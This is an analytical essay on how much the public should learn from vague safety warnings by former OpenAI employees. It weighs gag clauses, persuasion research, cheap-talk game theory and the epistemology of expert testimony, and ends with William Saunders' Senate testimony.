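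Suppose that a company's failings have a seriousness between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and that a former employee wants the public to think them as serious as possible. Speaking carries a penalty of *c* points on the same scale. If everyone who saw failings below some level *t* keeps quiet, the public will assume that a silent employee saw failings of seriousness *t*/2, the average for that group. An employee exactly at level *t* does equally well by speaking or keeping quiet, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

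If the penalty for speaking is 5, only people who saw failings below 10 keep quiet, and the public can take silence as a sign that things are mostly fine. If the penalty is 50 or more, nobody speaks, even about the worst failings, so silence leaves the public's estimate at 50, where it began.

Because OpenAI's terms were secret, the public also didn't know that the conditions for unraveling had failed. Before May 2024, an outsider might reasonably have assumed that speaking cost a former employee about 5, when the real cost was above 50, and would then have read the silence as close to an all-clear.

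Once the public knows about a gag, the company faces a choice like the student's. If it has nothing to hide, it loses little by releasing its former staff, and if it refuses, people will wonder why. OpenAI released most of its former staff within a week of Piper's first article, which fits the model. But a company facing that much bad press would probably have done so anyway.

People follow this reasoning only partly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested it with a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver had to respond. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and on average their predictions of how receivers would respond were about right. Without repeated feedback on how they had done, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

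Sah and Read reached a similar result with consumers in six experiments. People often failed to distinguish information a seller had deliberately withheld from information missing by accident. Even when they noticed that the seller was withholding something, they tended to interpret the omission charitably. They assumed the worst only when the omission was very obvious and they could compare several profiles side by side.

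Sellers seem to know this. Sah and Read cite a 2000 study of salad dressings in which almost all low-fat products disclosed their fat content, but only 60 percent of those with intermediate fat content and 20 percent of the fattiest did. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every missing label, the makers of the intermediate dressings would have had a strong reason to print one.

These results apply more directly to a company that publishes only some of its safety tests than to a former employee under a gag. Still, if people overlook a missing label on a bottle in front of them, most of the public had probably never drawn any conclusion from the silence of former OpenAI employees, so their estimate would not have fallen to 0.10 as it did in the example. Piper's article gave them their first reason to think about the silence.

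### Did OpenAI have safety failings to hide?

The least well supported number in the Bayesian example is the likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the clause itself, and the reply that such clauses are boilerplate is strong here. A clause is evidence of failings only if companies with failings use it more often than companies without them. Suppose 88 percent of companies without serious failings use a non-disclosure agreement, the share Balasubramanian and colleagues found among firms in general. Even if every company with serious failings used one, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.14, which would raise the reader's probability of serious failings only from 0.29 to 0.32. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence of failings.

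OpenAI's terms were harsher and probably much rarer, which allows a higher ratio but doesn't establish one. To raise the reader's probability above one half, the ratio would have to be about 2.5, meaning that companies with serious safety failings would have to be two and a half times as likely as others to threaten people's vested equity to prevent criticism. Nobody has measured this ratio, and a company can have other motives for such a threat, including fear of embarrassing stories about its executives or of putting off investors.

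The timing also counts against the harshest conclusion. By Kwon's account, the equity provision was four years older than the Superalignment team, so the company can't have introduced it to hide that team's struggle for compute. The company could have kept it for a similar reason, but that is harder to show.

There are also arguments for a ratio above 1. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) pointed out that employers can already sue for defamation if a former employee lies about them. A company worried only about lies would have less need for a non-disparagement clause.

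Evidence from other industries also suggests that silence and bad working conditions go together. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined state policies that limit the use of non-disclosure agreements to suppress talk about problems at work. After states adopted these limits, workplace safety and other working conditions improved, and employers filled vacancies more quickly. *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that similar restrictions led to substantially more whistleblower-initiated inspections by the federal workplace safety agency.

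So employers seem to let working conditions get worse when their staff can't talk. However, these studies cover workplace safety, which is unrelated to the dangers of advanced AI. They also look at what happened when the law changed, so they don't show whether the employers with the harshest contracts have the most to hide.

In at least one setting, the institutions that restrict disclosure are the good ones. Some business schools keep students' grades from recruiters. Gottlieb and Smetters found in *Grade Nondisclosure* that these policies are concentrated in highly ranked programs, so a recruiter who took missing grades as a sign of a weak school would avoid some of the best ones. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, because recruiters know that the grades are missing, while OpenAI tried to keep its restriction secret. Still, it is a reason not to assume that whoever blocks information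 is hiding something bad. On this evidence, a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 seems fair, and 1.5 is generous.

### Doubts about management's candour

The exit agreements are much better evidence about OpenAI's candour than about its safety, because outsiders don't have to guess at a hidden failing. Asking people to sign a contract and forbidding them to reveal its contents already shows a lack of candour. If the clauses were boilerplate, that helps explain the ban on criticism, but not why OpenAI pressed people to sign within days or gave no direct answer when Vox asked about the equity terms.

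It is less clear how far this lack of candour extends, since a company might be secretive about its contracts but frank about its safety tests. However, Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, recalls that when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, it said it did not trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. The board complained six months before the exit papers leaked, and it had seen Altman's conduct from a different position. Its complaint therefore gives the conclusion about candour some corroboration, although the board also gave the public few details.

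*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) found in seven experiments that people tend to judge someone's whole character by a refusal to answer. In one, 178 people played employers choosing between two applicants. One applicant admitted to once getting an F, and the other declined to state their worst grade. *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016) reports that 89 percent chose the applicant who admitted the F, even though the other could not have done worse.

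Participants guessed that the silent applicant's worst grade was better than an F, but still found that applicant less trustworthy. John told the Harvard Gazette that she had first expected people to assume the worst about the missing answer (*Research gives edge to fessing up*, 2016). The researchers also tested trust with real money. One player received $5 and could pass any of it to a partner, and the researchers tripled whatever the player passed on. The partner then decided how much to send back. Players passed less money to partners who had declined to answer personal questions.

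The participants trusted the silent person less without thinking worse of the hidden fact. If readers treat companies the same way, the exit agreements could damage OpenAI's reputation for honesty without convincing anyone that its models are dangerous. That is a large assumption, because the experiments were about strangers' grades, drug use and sexual health, and involved no companies or contracts.

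People judged someone harshly only when that person had chosen to hide the information, and John added that the effect arises where people expect an answer, such as after a direct question. A former employee under a gag may want to speak but be unable to afford it, so an audience that knows about the contract should blame the company instead. Before the leak, audiences didn't know about the contract, so a former OpenAI researcher who dodged a question about the company could easily have seemed shifty.

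The experiments may also explain why a company might misjudge the risk of hiding something. When 103 people imagined they had smoked marijuana and that a job application asked about drugs, 70 percent chose not to answer, although a similar group playing employers preferred applicants who admitted using them. John suspects people learn to fear disclosure because they see others' shock at an embarrassing admission but rarely notice the trust they lose by staying silent.

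### How a ban on speech can change minds without adding evidence

A gag can also affect people's opinions in ways that have little to do with its value as evidence. In 1973 the psychologists Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold told students they would hear a speech taking a particular position, then told them that a group had censored it. Whether they were told the censor was a group they liked or one they disliked, students became keener to hear the speech and moved toward its position. Worchel and Arnold attributed this to reactance, the urge to push back when someone takes away a freedom. When the experimenter overruled the censor and promised to play the speech after all, students tended to agree with a censor they liked and disagree with one they disliked.

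In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) followed this up with 194 students. One of their speeches argued that universities should never allow police on campus, which most students opposed. The supposed censor was either the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, which they didn't. To make the censor seem expert, the researchers also told some students that it had just completed a two-year study of the subject.

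The researchers measured opinion on a 21-point scale, where 1 meant agreement and 21 disagreement. Students who still expected to hear the speech about police averaged 16.44. Three of the four censored groups averaged between 10.95 and 12.42, four to five points closer to agreeing with a speech they never heard. The fourth group, whose censor was both liked and apparently expert, averaged 17.52, which was not significantly different from the uncensored students.

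Like the students, readers of the Vox articles learned that someone had suppressed speech they might otherwise have heard. They could also guess that some of it would have been critical, since the clause only banned criticism. But the students knew exactly which position the censor had suppressed, while nobody outside OpenAI knew what its former staff would have said. The students were also giving an opinion on campus rules, and may be harder to persuade on a factual question such as whether a company skipped safety tests.

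If the effect does carry over, a careful reader should try to correct for it, because the students hadn't learned anything about policing and the reasons they attributed to the censor didn't explain their reaction. The exception may matter too, since people who admire OpenAI's expertise and already think AI warnings are overblown might side with the company when they hear that it has silenced its critics.

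Other experiments tested secret information that people do get to see. In three experiments on US foreign policy, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people take secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they rated government documents higher in quality if they thought the documents were secret. The researchers wrote in the New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries.

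The same habit of mind might help an insider who says "I can't tell you what I saw", since listeners may imagine that the secret facts are weightier than the public ones. But Travers and colleagues gave people documents to judge, whereas a gagged researcher can only hint that something exists. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) comes closer to that situation. In its survey experiments, selective hints from unnamed officials could increase public support for military action because people inferred that the action would succeed. Those hints favored the government's policy, though, while a gagged researcher's hints count against the company that holds the secrets.

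*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment that varied the government's stated reason for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they accepted it more readily if it protected sensitive information and less readily if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If people apply the same standard to companies, they will be less tolerant of a non-disparagement clause than of a confidentiality duty that protects a model's design.

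### Salib's argument from the departures

Salib, a law professor, published his article in Lawfare on 22 May 2024, the day Vox published its second article on the exit agreements. He concludes that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously", but he doesn't mention the agreements. Apart from statements by Leike and Kokotajlo, his evidence is mostly the departures of Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Kokotajlo's governance team colleague Cullen O'Keefe, and before them the board members who had tried to remove Altman.

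Salib argues that these employees would have left OpenAI only if it had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. He reasons that if they sincerely thought AI might be catastrophic, OpenAI was arguably the best place for them to work, because it had the most advanced models to study, plenty of money and talented colleagues. It was also a good place to raise the alarm from if someone built a dangerous system. By leaving, they gave up perhaps their best chance of making progress on the problem they thought most important.

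He then considers two other explanations. The first is that safety work had become unnecessary and the heads of an obsolete team were trying to stay relevant. He finds this implausible because Leike and Sutskever were skilled enough to move to well-paid, prestigious work on making OpenAI's models more capable. The second is that people inside the company had come to disagree in good faith about the danger. He answers that it was still irresponsible to disband the safety team ten months after creating it, while its own experts remained alarmed. He concludes that either the company has stopped taking safety seriously or the departing experts are all "delusional".

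The argument sensibly relies on what people did. People give up a lot when they resign, and no exit agreement can conceal a resignation. But the final choice leaves out some ordinary possibilities. Sutskever had voted as a board member to remove Altman, and his position at the company would have been awkward afterwards whatever its safety policy was. A researcher can also leave because a rival offers better conditions for the same work. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he had not given up on safety research.

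Salib's argument also depends on how independent the departures were. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the four researchers was twice as likely to resign from a company that had abandoned safety as from one that hadn't. If all four decided independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be 16, which would raise the probability that the company had abandoned safety from 0.30 to 0.87. If they were all reacting to one dispute with the leadership, the ratio might be nearer 2, which would raise the probability only to 0.46. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between, because Leike and Sutskever left the same team almost together, while Kokotajlo had already left a different one.

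The exit agreements don't undermine this reasoning, since the four resignations were public regardless of what anyone had signed. They do weaken one possible reply to Salib, that other researchers left OpenAI without complaint, because until that week many of them could have lost their equity by complaining.

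## How far can a credible speaker persuade without details?

Most people who read Leike's thread in May 2024 could not judge OpenAI's safety work for themselves, but they could see that he had co-led its Superalignment team. His warning therefore relied heavily on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. It was much weaker in argument quality, which is the strength of a message's reasons and evidence, regardless of who states them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people weigh the two. Most of their experiments used students and topics such as exams and consumer products, so the results apply to AI warnings only by analogy.

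### Two routes to a changed mind

According to the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, a message can change someone's mind in two ways. On the central route, people think about the arguments and accept the conclusion if the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they give the arguments little thought and rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's job title. "Elaboration" means thinking about the issue, and people do more of it when they care about the outcome and know enough to follow the arguments. Attitudes formed on the central route tend to last longer and predict behavior better.

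*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording in favor of requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The researchers told half of them that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that it would come in ten years, after they had left. They also told some students that the recording came from a class at a local high school, and others that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.

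Every recording gave eight arguments. The strong version used statistics and other data, such as evidence that falling test scores at other universities had recovered after those universities introduced such exams. The weak version relied more on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. In the table, a higher score means more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

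| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | Strong arguments, high-school class | Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | Weak arguments, high-school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 on this scale compared with weak ones, while naming the Carnegie Commission as the source instead of a high-school class raised it by only about 0.1. Among students with nothing at stake, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the Carnegie Commission's name added about 0.7.

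Weak arguments did not persuade students who cared about the outcome, even when they came from the expert source, the Carnegie Commission. These students' agreement score of −0.38 was slightly lower than that of students who had heard nothing, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Students with nothing at stake were nearly as favorable after weak arguments from the Commission as after strong ones.

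A casual newspaper reader, like a student who will graduate before the exam starts, has little at stake and may accept an OpenAI researcher's warning without evidence. A legislator drafting a safety bill, or an engineer deciding whether to join OpenAI, has more reason to look for evidence. Based on these results, a vague warning should be most persuasive to people who have the least to decide.

The comparison is imperfect, because Petty and colleagues picked their weak arguments for having provoked objections when students read them in an earlier test. Leike's line about shiny products contains no silly argument to object to, so a careful reader might find it thin but not wrong.

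The students also rated the speaker's qualifications from 1 to 11. The Carnegie label raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. People apparently infer expertise from good reasons even more than from a title. An insider who leaves out the reasons because of confidentiality may therefore seem less expert as well as less convincing.

### How credibility colors an ambiguous message

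Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, ran the experiment closest to a vague warning, because some participants read a message that was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. They used a different theory, the heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1980. It began with the question of whether people always change their minds by scrutinizing arguments or sometimes do so with less effort (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). Heuristic processing means applying a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Systematic processing means working through the message's content. People can do both at once, and one can affect the other.

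Students read a description of a new telephone answering machine. Some thought the description came from *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, and others thought it came from sales staff at Kmart, a discount store. The description made the machine look clearly good, clearly poor or hard to judge. The researchers also varied how much the task mattered. They told some students that their opinions would strongly influence whether the machine went on sale locally, and told others that their opinions would count for very little.

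When the task seemed unimportant, only the source affected the students' opinions. They rated a poor machine backed by the magazine above a good one backed by the store, because they made little use of the description.

When the task seemed important and the description was clear, the students took its content into account. If the content contradicted what they expected from the source, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak reasons for buying the machine, only the content affected their opinion. If the content matched their expectations, the source and the content each affected their opinion independently.

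When the description was ambiguous, however, the source influenced even the students who thought the task was important and read carefully. The same features prompted more favorable thoughts if the students believed they were reading *Consumer Reports*, and those thoughts then shaped their opinion of the machine.

Readers interpret an ambiguous fact using what they already believe about the speaker. For example, when Leike said his team was "struggling for compute", a reader who respects him may take him to mean that OpenAI denied its safety team the computing power it needed, while a reader who thinks he left because he lost an internal argument may hear a routine complaint, since every team at an AI company wants more computing power. Both have considered the evidence, and both can feel that it supports them. If Leike had given his team's share of the compute, they would have had much less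 room to disagree about what he meant.

If insider warnings work the same way, a speaker whom the audience already respects loses less by being vague than Petty and colleagues' results suggest, because careful readers will fill the gaps in the speaker's favor. Vagueness hurts a speaker the audience distrusts, because readers will assume the speaker has a grudge or wants attention. A vague warning should therefore divide readers by their prior opinion of the speaker. A company also has good reason to respond by questioning the speaker's motives, since that can change how people read every unclear sentence in the warning.

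Other researchers found this influence under narrower conditions. In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), experimenters put college-age participants in a happy or sad mood, then had them read a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad participants more, and it biased their thoughts about the message. Alarming news about AI might also lower a reader's mood, but the experimenters induced sadness rather than fear, and they described the test as preliminary.

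Knowing a lot about a subject may not help much either. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) cites evidence that politically sophisticated citizens also look for confirmation of their views and for flaws in arguments against them. The students had no long-standing opinion about the answering machine, but people who follow AI closely often have firm opinions about OpenAI, which may affect how they judge a vague warning more than the speaker's reputation does.

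Maheswaran and Chaiken found in an earlier experiment that people with little at stake processed a message carefully only when the information they received conflicted. A famous name could therefore draw attention to how little a warning contains, because someone who expects a senior researcher to reveal something damning may start to ask why the statement gives no event or date.

Some psychologists doubt that persuasion has two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) acknowledged that the two models described here had inspired most research at the time, but argued for a single route on which facts about the speaker and facts about the issue are both evidence. Experimenters usually describe the source in a line and the arguments at length, which would help explain why inattentive people use only the source. On this view, Leike's former job is relevant evidence whose strength a careful reader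 has to judge, and giving it weight is not a shortcut.

### How much credibility adds, and how quickly it fades

*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 datasets covering 4,502 people. In each, one group received a message from a credible source and another received the same message from a less credible one. Their attitudes were measured immediately afterwards and again later, after about two weeks on average. The paper reports the difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

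The overall effect of credibility was 0.35 at first and 0.21 later. At 0.35, the average person who heard the credible source is more persuaded than about 64 percent of those who heard the less credible one. At 0.21, the figure is about 58 percent. It would be 50 percent if credibility made no difference.

Credibility had the largest effect on people who knew little about the subject and had no existing attitude toward it. The effect was 0.75 immediately and 0.35 later. Among people who knew similarly little but already had an attitude, it was 0.33 and then 0.19. Many members of the public had probably never formed a view of OpenAI's safety culture before Leike's thread, so his credentials may have had a strong effect on them that day and about half that effect a couple of weeks later.

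Kumkale and colleagues also list results from James McCroskey's 1966 experiments, which used speeches on capital punishment and federal control of education, some with evidence and some without. Averaged over four comparisons of each kind, the credible speaker's advantage was about 0.21 when the speech included evidence and 0.35 when it did not. Four to seven weeks later, the advantage had fallen to 0.04 for speeches with evidence but was still about 0.30 for speeches without it.

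People relied more on who was speaking when the speech gave less evidence, and this lasted for weeks. The pattern was uneven and slightly reversed in one of the four pairs. The figures measure the gap between two speakers, so they don't show that leaving out evidence made either one more persuasive. Evidence could have made both more persuasive while narrowing the gap between them.

A warning can also gain influence as people forget their doubts about its source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and colleagues named it in 1949 after finding that a US Army propaganda film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than after five days. A later explanation is that people remember the message but stop connecting it with their reason for discounting it, such as an untrustworthy source.

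Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 datasets and found that the sleeper effect is usually small. People who had a reason to discount the message moved towards it by 0.08 over time, but so did people who had never received it. People who heard the message from a credible source moved away from it by 0.21. There was a real increase, of 0.25, when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments and learned only afterwards that they should discount them.

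OpenAI's dispute with the three employees it fired in 2026 could follow that order. A reader might hear the employees' safety concerns first and learn later that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. If the concerns came with good reasons, the reader might remember the reasons after forgetting the accusation. A vague warning gives the reader much less to remember, so time is unlikely to repair the damage from an attack on the speaker's character.

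All these figures have large limitations. In the sleeper-effect data, 88 percent of the samples were university students, only 5 percent were randomly selected adults, and 94 percent of the messages were presented in a laboratory or classroom. The average delay before the first follow-up was 18 days, whereas the argument over OpenAI's safety culture has lasted for years. Kumkale and colleagues included only messages that contained arguments, so their averages do not cover warnings that only express fear. They also required a clear contrast between a credible source and a non-credible one. Leike and Altman both knew OpenAI well, so credentials probably gave either of them a smaller advantage when the public had to choose between them.

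### What details add

An advocate might have good reasons to leave details out. In *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* (1998), a review of many earlier experiments, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe explains that each additional claim gives the audience something else to dispute. People who have to fill in missing steps may also find the conclusion more convincing because they helped reach it. But spelling out good support could persuade people directly and make the speaker seem more honest and better informed.

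On average, explicit support made messages more persuasive. O'Keefe's later summary, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), gives the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with persuasion was 0.14 for laying out arguments more completely, across 18 studies, and 0.07 for naming the sources of information, across 13 studies. The sources named were mostly ones that an audience would respect.

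On the scale used for credibility, the correlations of 0.14 and 0.07 convert to *d* values of about 0.28 and 0.14. Fuller arguments therefore helped roughly as much as a credible source, which added 0.35 at first and 0.21 later. The comparison is rough because it spans different sets of experiments, but it suggests that an insider who has to leave out supporting facts loses a modest amount of persuasiveness with an ordinary audience. The loss could be much greater with a reporter or regulator who can't act without those facts.

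Some kinds of detail are not confidential. Across another 18 studies, O'Keefe also found that specific recommendations had an advantage of about 0.10 over general ones. One of those studies compared detailed dental advice with broad advice. A former researcher could make a specific recommendation, such as a ten-day outside test before each release, without revealing how their old employer tests its models, though the accusation behind it would remain as vague as before.

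Answering objections also helps a little. Across 42 studies, messages that raised an opposing argument and refuted it had an advantage of 0.08 over messages that ignored the other side. Messages that mentioned an opposing argument without answering it did slightly worse than one-sided ones, at −0.05 across 65 studies. An insider who has a good reply to the company's objection but can't give it without disclosing an internal document would therefore do better, for persuasion alone, not to raise the objection.

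Details can also persuade when they prove nothing about the main claim. *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, by the psychologist Brad Bell, describes an experiment he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which one witness said the defendant was guilty and another said he was not. In one version, the defense witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In another, the witness recalled that the dropped items were a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

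When the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47 percent of students voted to convict after the vague defense testimony, but only 6 percent did after the detailed version. When nobody asked her about the items, the details made no significant difference. The students seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembered the sweets would also remember the face.

That inference may be wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details. He also reports that in four later studies, he and a colleague found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty. So the fall from 47 to 6 percent, though striking, comes from one setting and is a poor guide to what small details usually do.

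Still, a dispute between a company and a former employee can resemble that case. The company can describe its safety teams and published tests in as much detail as it likes, while an insider bound by confidentiality has to decline when an interviewer asks what happened in a particular meeting. An audience that doesn't know about the confidentiality duty may see the insider as similar to the witness who couldn't remember.

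### What an unverifiable alarm can convey

The experiments show how people respond to a speaker, but not how much they should learn from one. Economists have studied this with models in which everyone reasons well. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two approaches. In Grossman and Milgrom's, speakers can withhold facts but not lie about them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied messages that the audience cannot verify.

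Suppose the seriousness of a company's safety failings, *s*, can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An insider who knows *s* sends the public a message, and the public then forms an estimate, *y*. The public wants its estimate to be accurate, so its loss is (*y* − *s*)². The insider wants the estimate to be slightly higher than *s*, so the insider's loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)², where *b*, the bias towards alarm, is 0.05 in this example. The insider could be sincere and believe that the public tends to react too weakly.

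The public cannot rely on an exact report from the insider, even with such a small bias. If the public believed every number, an insider who knew that *s* was 0.60 would say 0.65. The public would learn to subtract 0.05, the insider would start adding more, and the numbers would lose their meaning. Crawford and Sobel proved that the insider can in effect reveal only which of several intervals contains *s*.

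The intervals have to be arranged so that the insider gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. When the public hears a message, its best estimate is the midpoint of that interval. An insider whose *s* lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must like both estimates equally, so the insider's ideal estimate, *s* + *b*, has to be halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries in order are *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂, this means

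*a*₁ + *b* = (*a*₀ + 2*a*₁ + *a*₂) / 4,

which rearranges to

*a*₂ − *a*₁ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + 4*b*.

Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 in this example. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is about 0.13. The boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth interval does not fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.

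The insider can thus send at most three informative messages, which we could call "fine", "worrying" and "alarming". From the strongest, the public learns only that *s* is above 0.47, so its best estimate is 0.73 whether the truth is 0.5 or 1. An insider who has seen something catastrophic cannot convey that by using stronger words, because an insider who has seen something moderately bad would use the same words.

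Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can be more informative when the speaker and the audience want more similar things. Repeating the calculation with other values of *b* shows how quickly the information disappears as their goals diverge.

| Insider's bias towards alarm | Largest number of distinct messages | Meaning of the strongest alarm | Public's estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
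| 0.01 | 7 | above 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 3 | above 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 2 | above 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 2 | above 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nothing | 0.50 |

These are the best cases, because the game also has an equilibrium with any smaller number of messages, down to one, according to a theorem in lecture slides from Columbia University. With a single message, the public expects to learn nothing from insiders, and insiders have no reason to choose their words carefully.

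In the model, an alarmed speaker's reassurances deserve attention because they are more precise than the speaker's warnings. With a bias of 0.05, "fine" means that *s* is below 0.13, a much narrower range than "alarming" covers. Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors went against the direction of his warning, so a listener should take it seriously. Such an admission is informative, but by O'Keefe's figures it may make a speaker somewhat less persuasive unless they answer it, as Coxon did with his argument about racing.

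A warning can stay vague even without a confidentiality duty. The insider in this model has signed no exit agreement, yet can say nothing more precise than "above 0.47". A checkable claim would solve the problem, because the public wouldn't have to guess how much the speaker was exaggerating. Real warnings probably fall between these two cases. Colleagues may lose respect for a researcher they catch exaggerating, and that risk gives the researcher's words some weight even when outsiders can't check them.

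### When trusting an insider is justified

Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson can have good reasons to trust an expert. Goldman (2001), *Experts*, discusses John Hardwig's view that such trust is necessarily blind, because the layperson cannot assess the expert's reasons. It also discusses Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a person's statement by itself gives others some reason to believe it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. That principle doesn't help much when Leike and OpenAI disagree, because it gives people some reason to believe each of them.

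Goldman answers that a listener can look for evidence about the speaker. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, we should be more willing to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is nine years old, even if we can't follow a proof. In another of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

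A juror can make a similar check on an eyewitness by finding out whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. An outsider can often confirm a departing researcher's job title and dates of employment. Leike ran the team that he said was short of compute, so he was in an excellent position to know. It is harder to say what position someone would need to be in to know that a whole company's culture had changed, or that AI will one day escape human control. A vague warning makes the check difficult because listeners don't know what the speaker claims to have seen, so they can't judge whether he was in a position to see it.

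Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and their track records. Leike had strong credentials. The evidence about his interests was mixed, since he seems to have taken a financial risk by criticising OpenAI but joined its competitor Anthropic later that month. His thread gave few arguments that an outsider could weigh. To judge his track record, a layperson would need to find earlier claims of his that events had confirmed or refuted, and his statement about shiny products is so vague that it will be hard to check in this way later.

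Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the claim was true, like a disciple who accepts whatever a guru teaches. The same caution applies to the signatures on the June 2024 open letter and to the resignations in Salib's argument. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady rejects the general principle and argues that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady's view has some merit here. A colleague who accepts Leike's account without having seen the evidence may still have worked with him for years and know how reliable he is, which most of the public doesn't.

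*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes the more pessimistic view that laypeople should stop trying to settle disputes between experts, because they can't judge the issue themselves and judging the experts won't reliably lead them to a better justified belief either. This is a serious worry for disputes about how dangerous future AI will be, since distinguished researchers disagree and there is no settled record to compare them by. It is much less serious for a claim about what happened inside a company, because the speaker is closer to an eyewitness than to a forecaster.

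A departing safety researcher's accusation that the company neglects safety should move a reasonable reader more than a general fear of advanced AI, even if neither includes a detail the reader can check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reader starts with a 30 percent probability that the company has serious safety failings. Many safety researchers feared advanced AI before they were hired, so perhaps 80 percent would voice that fear on leaving a company with serious failings, and 60 percent on leaving one without. Hearing that fear multiplies the odds by only 1.33 and raises the probability to 36 percent. If 40 percent would accuse a company with serious failings of neglecting safety, but only 10 percent would accuse one without them, the accusation multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability from 30 to 63 percent. The accusation counts for more because a researcher of ordinary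 honesty would be much less likely to make it about a careful company.

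## Are insiders vague because they are gagged?

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, which allows a rough before-and-after test. If the clauses were the reason warnings were vague, those released should soon have started giving events, dates and figures.

A few former insiders did become more specific that year, and William Saunders changed the most. He resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI, where he last managed a four-person team that studied the inner workings of language models. In *William S's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from before the release, he described his research and said when he had left but not why. When someone asked why he had quit, he replied "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus*.

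In September, Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Most of his statement was fears and judgements, such as his view that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". But *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) also contains a checkable claim that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates and didn't describe the flaws, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's security records would have known what to look for. Later in the hearing, which Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, he added that OpenAI often gave customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do.

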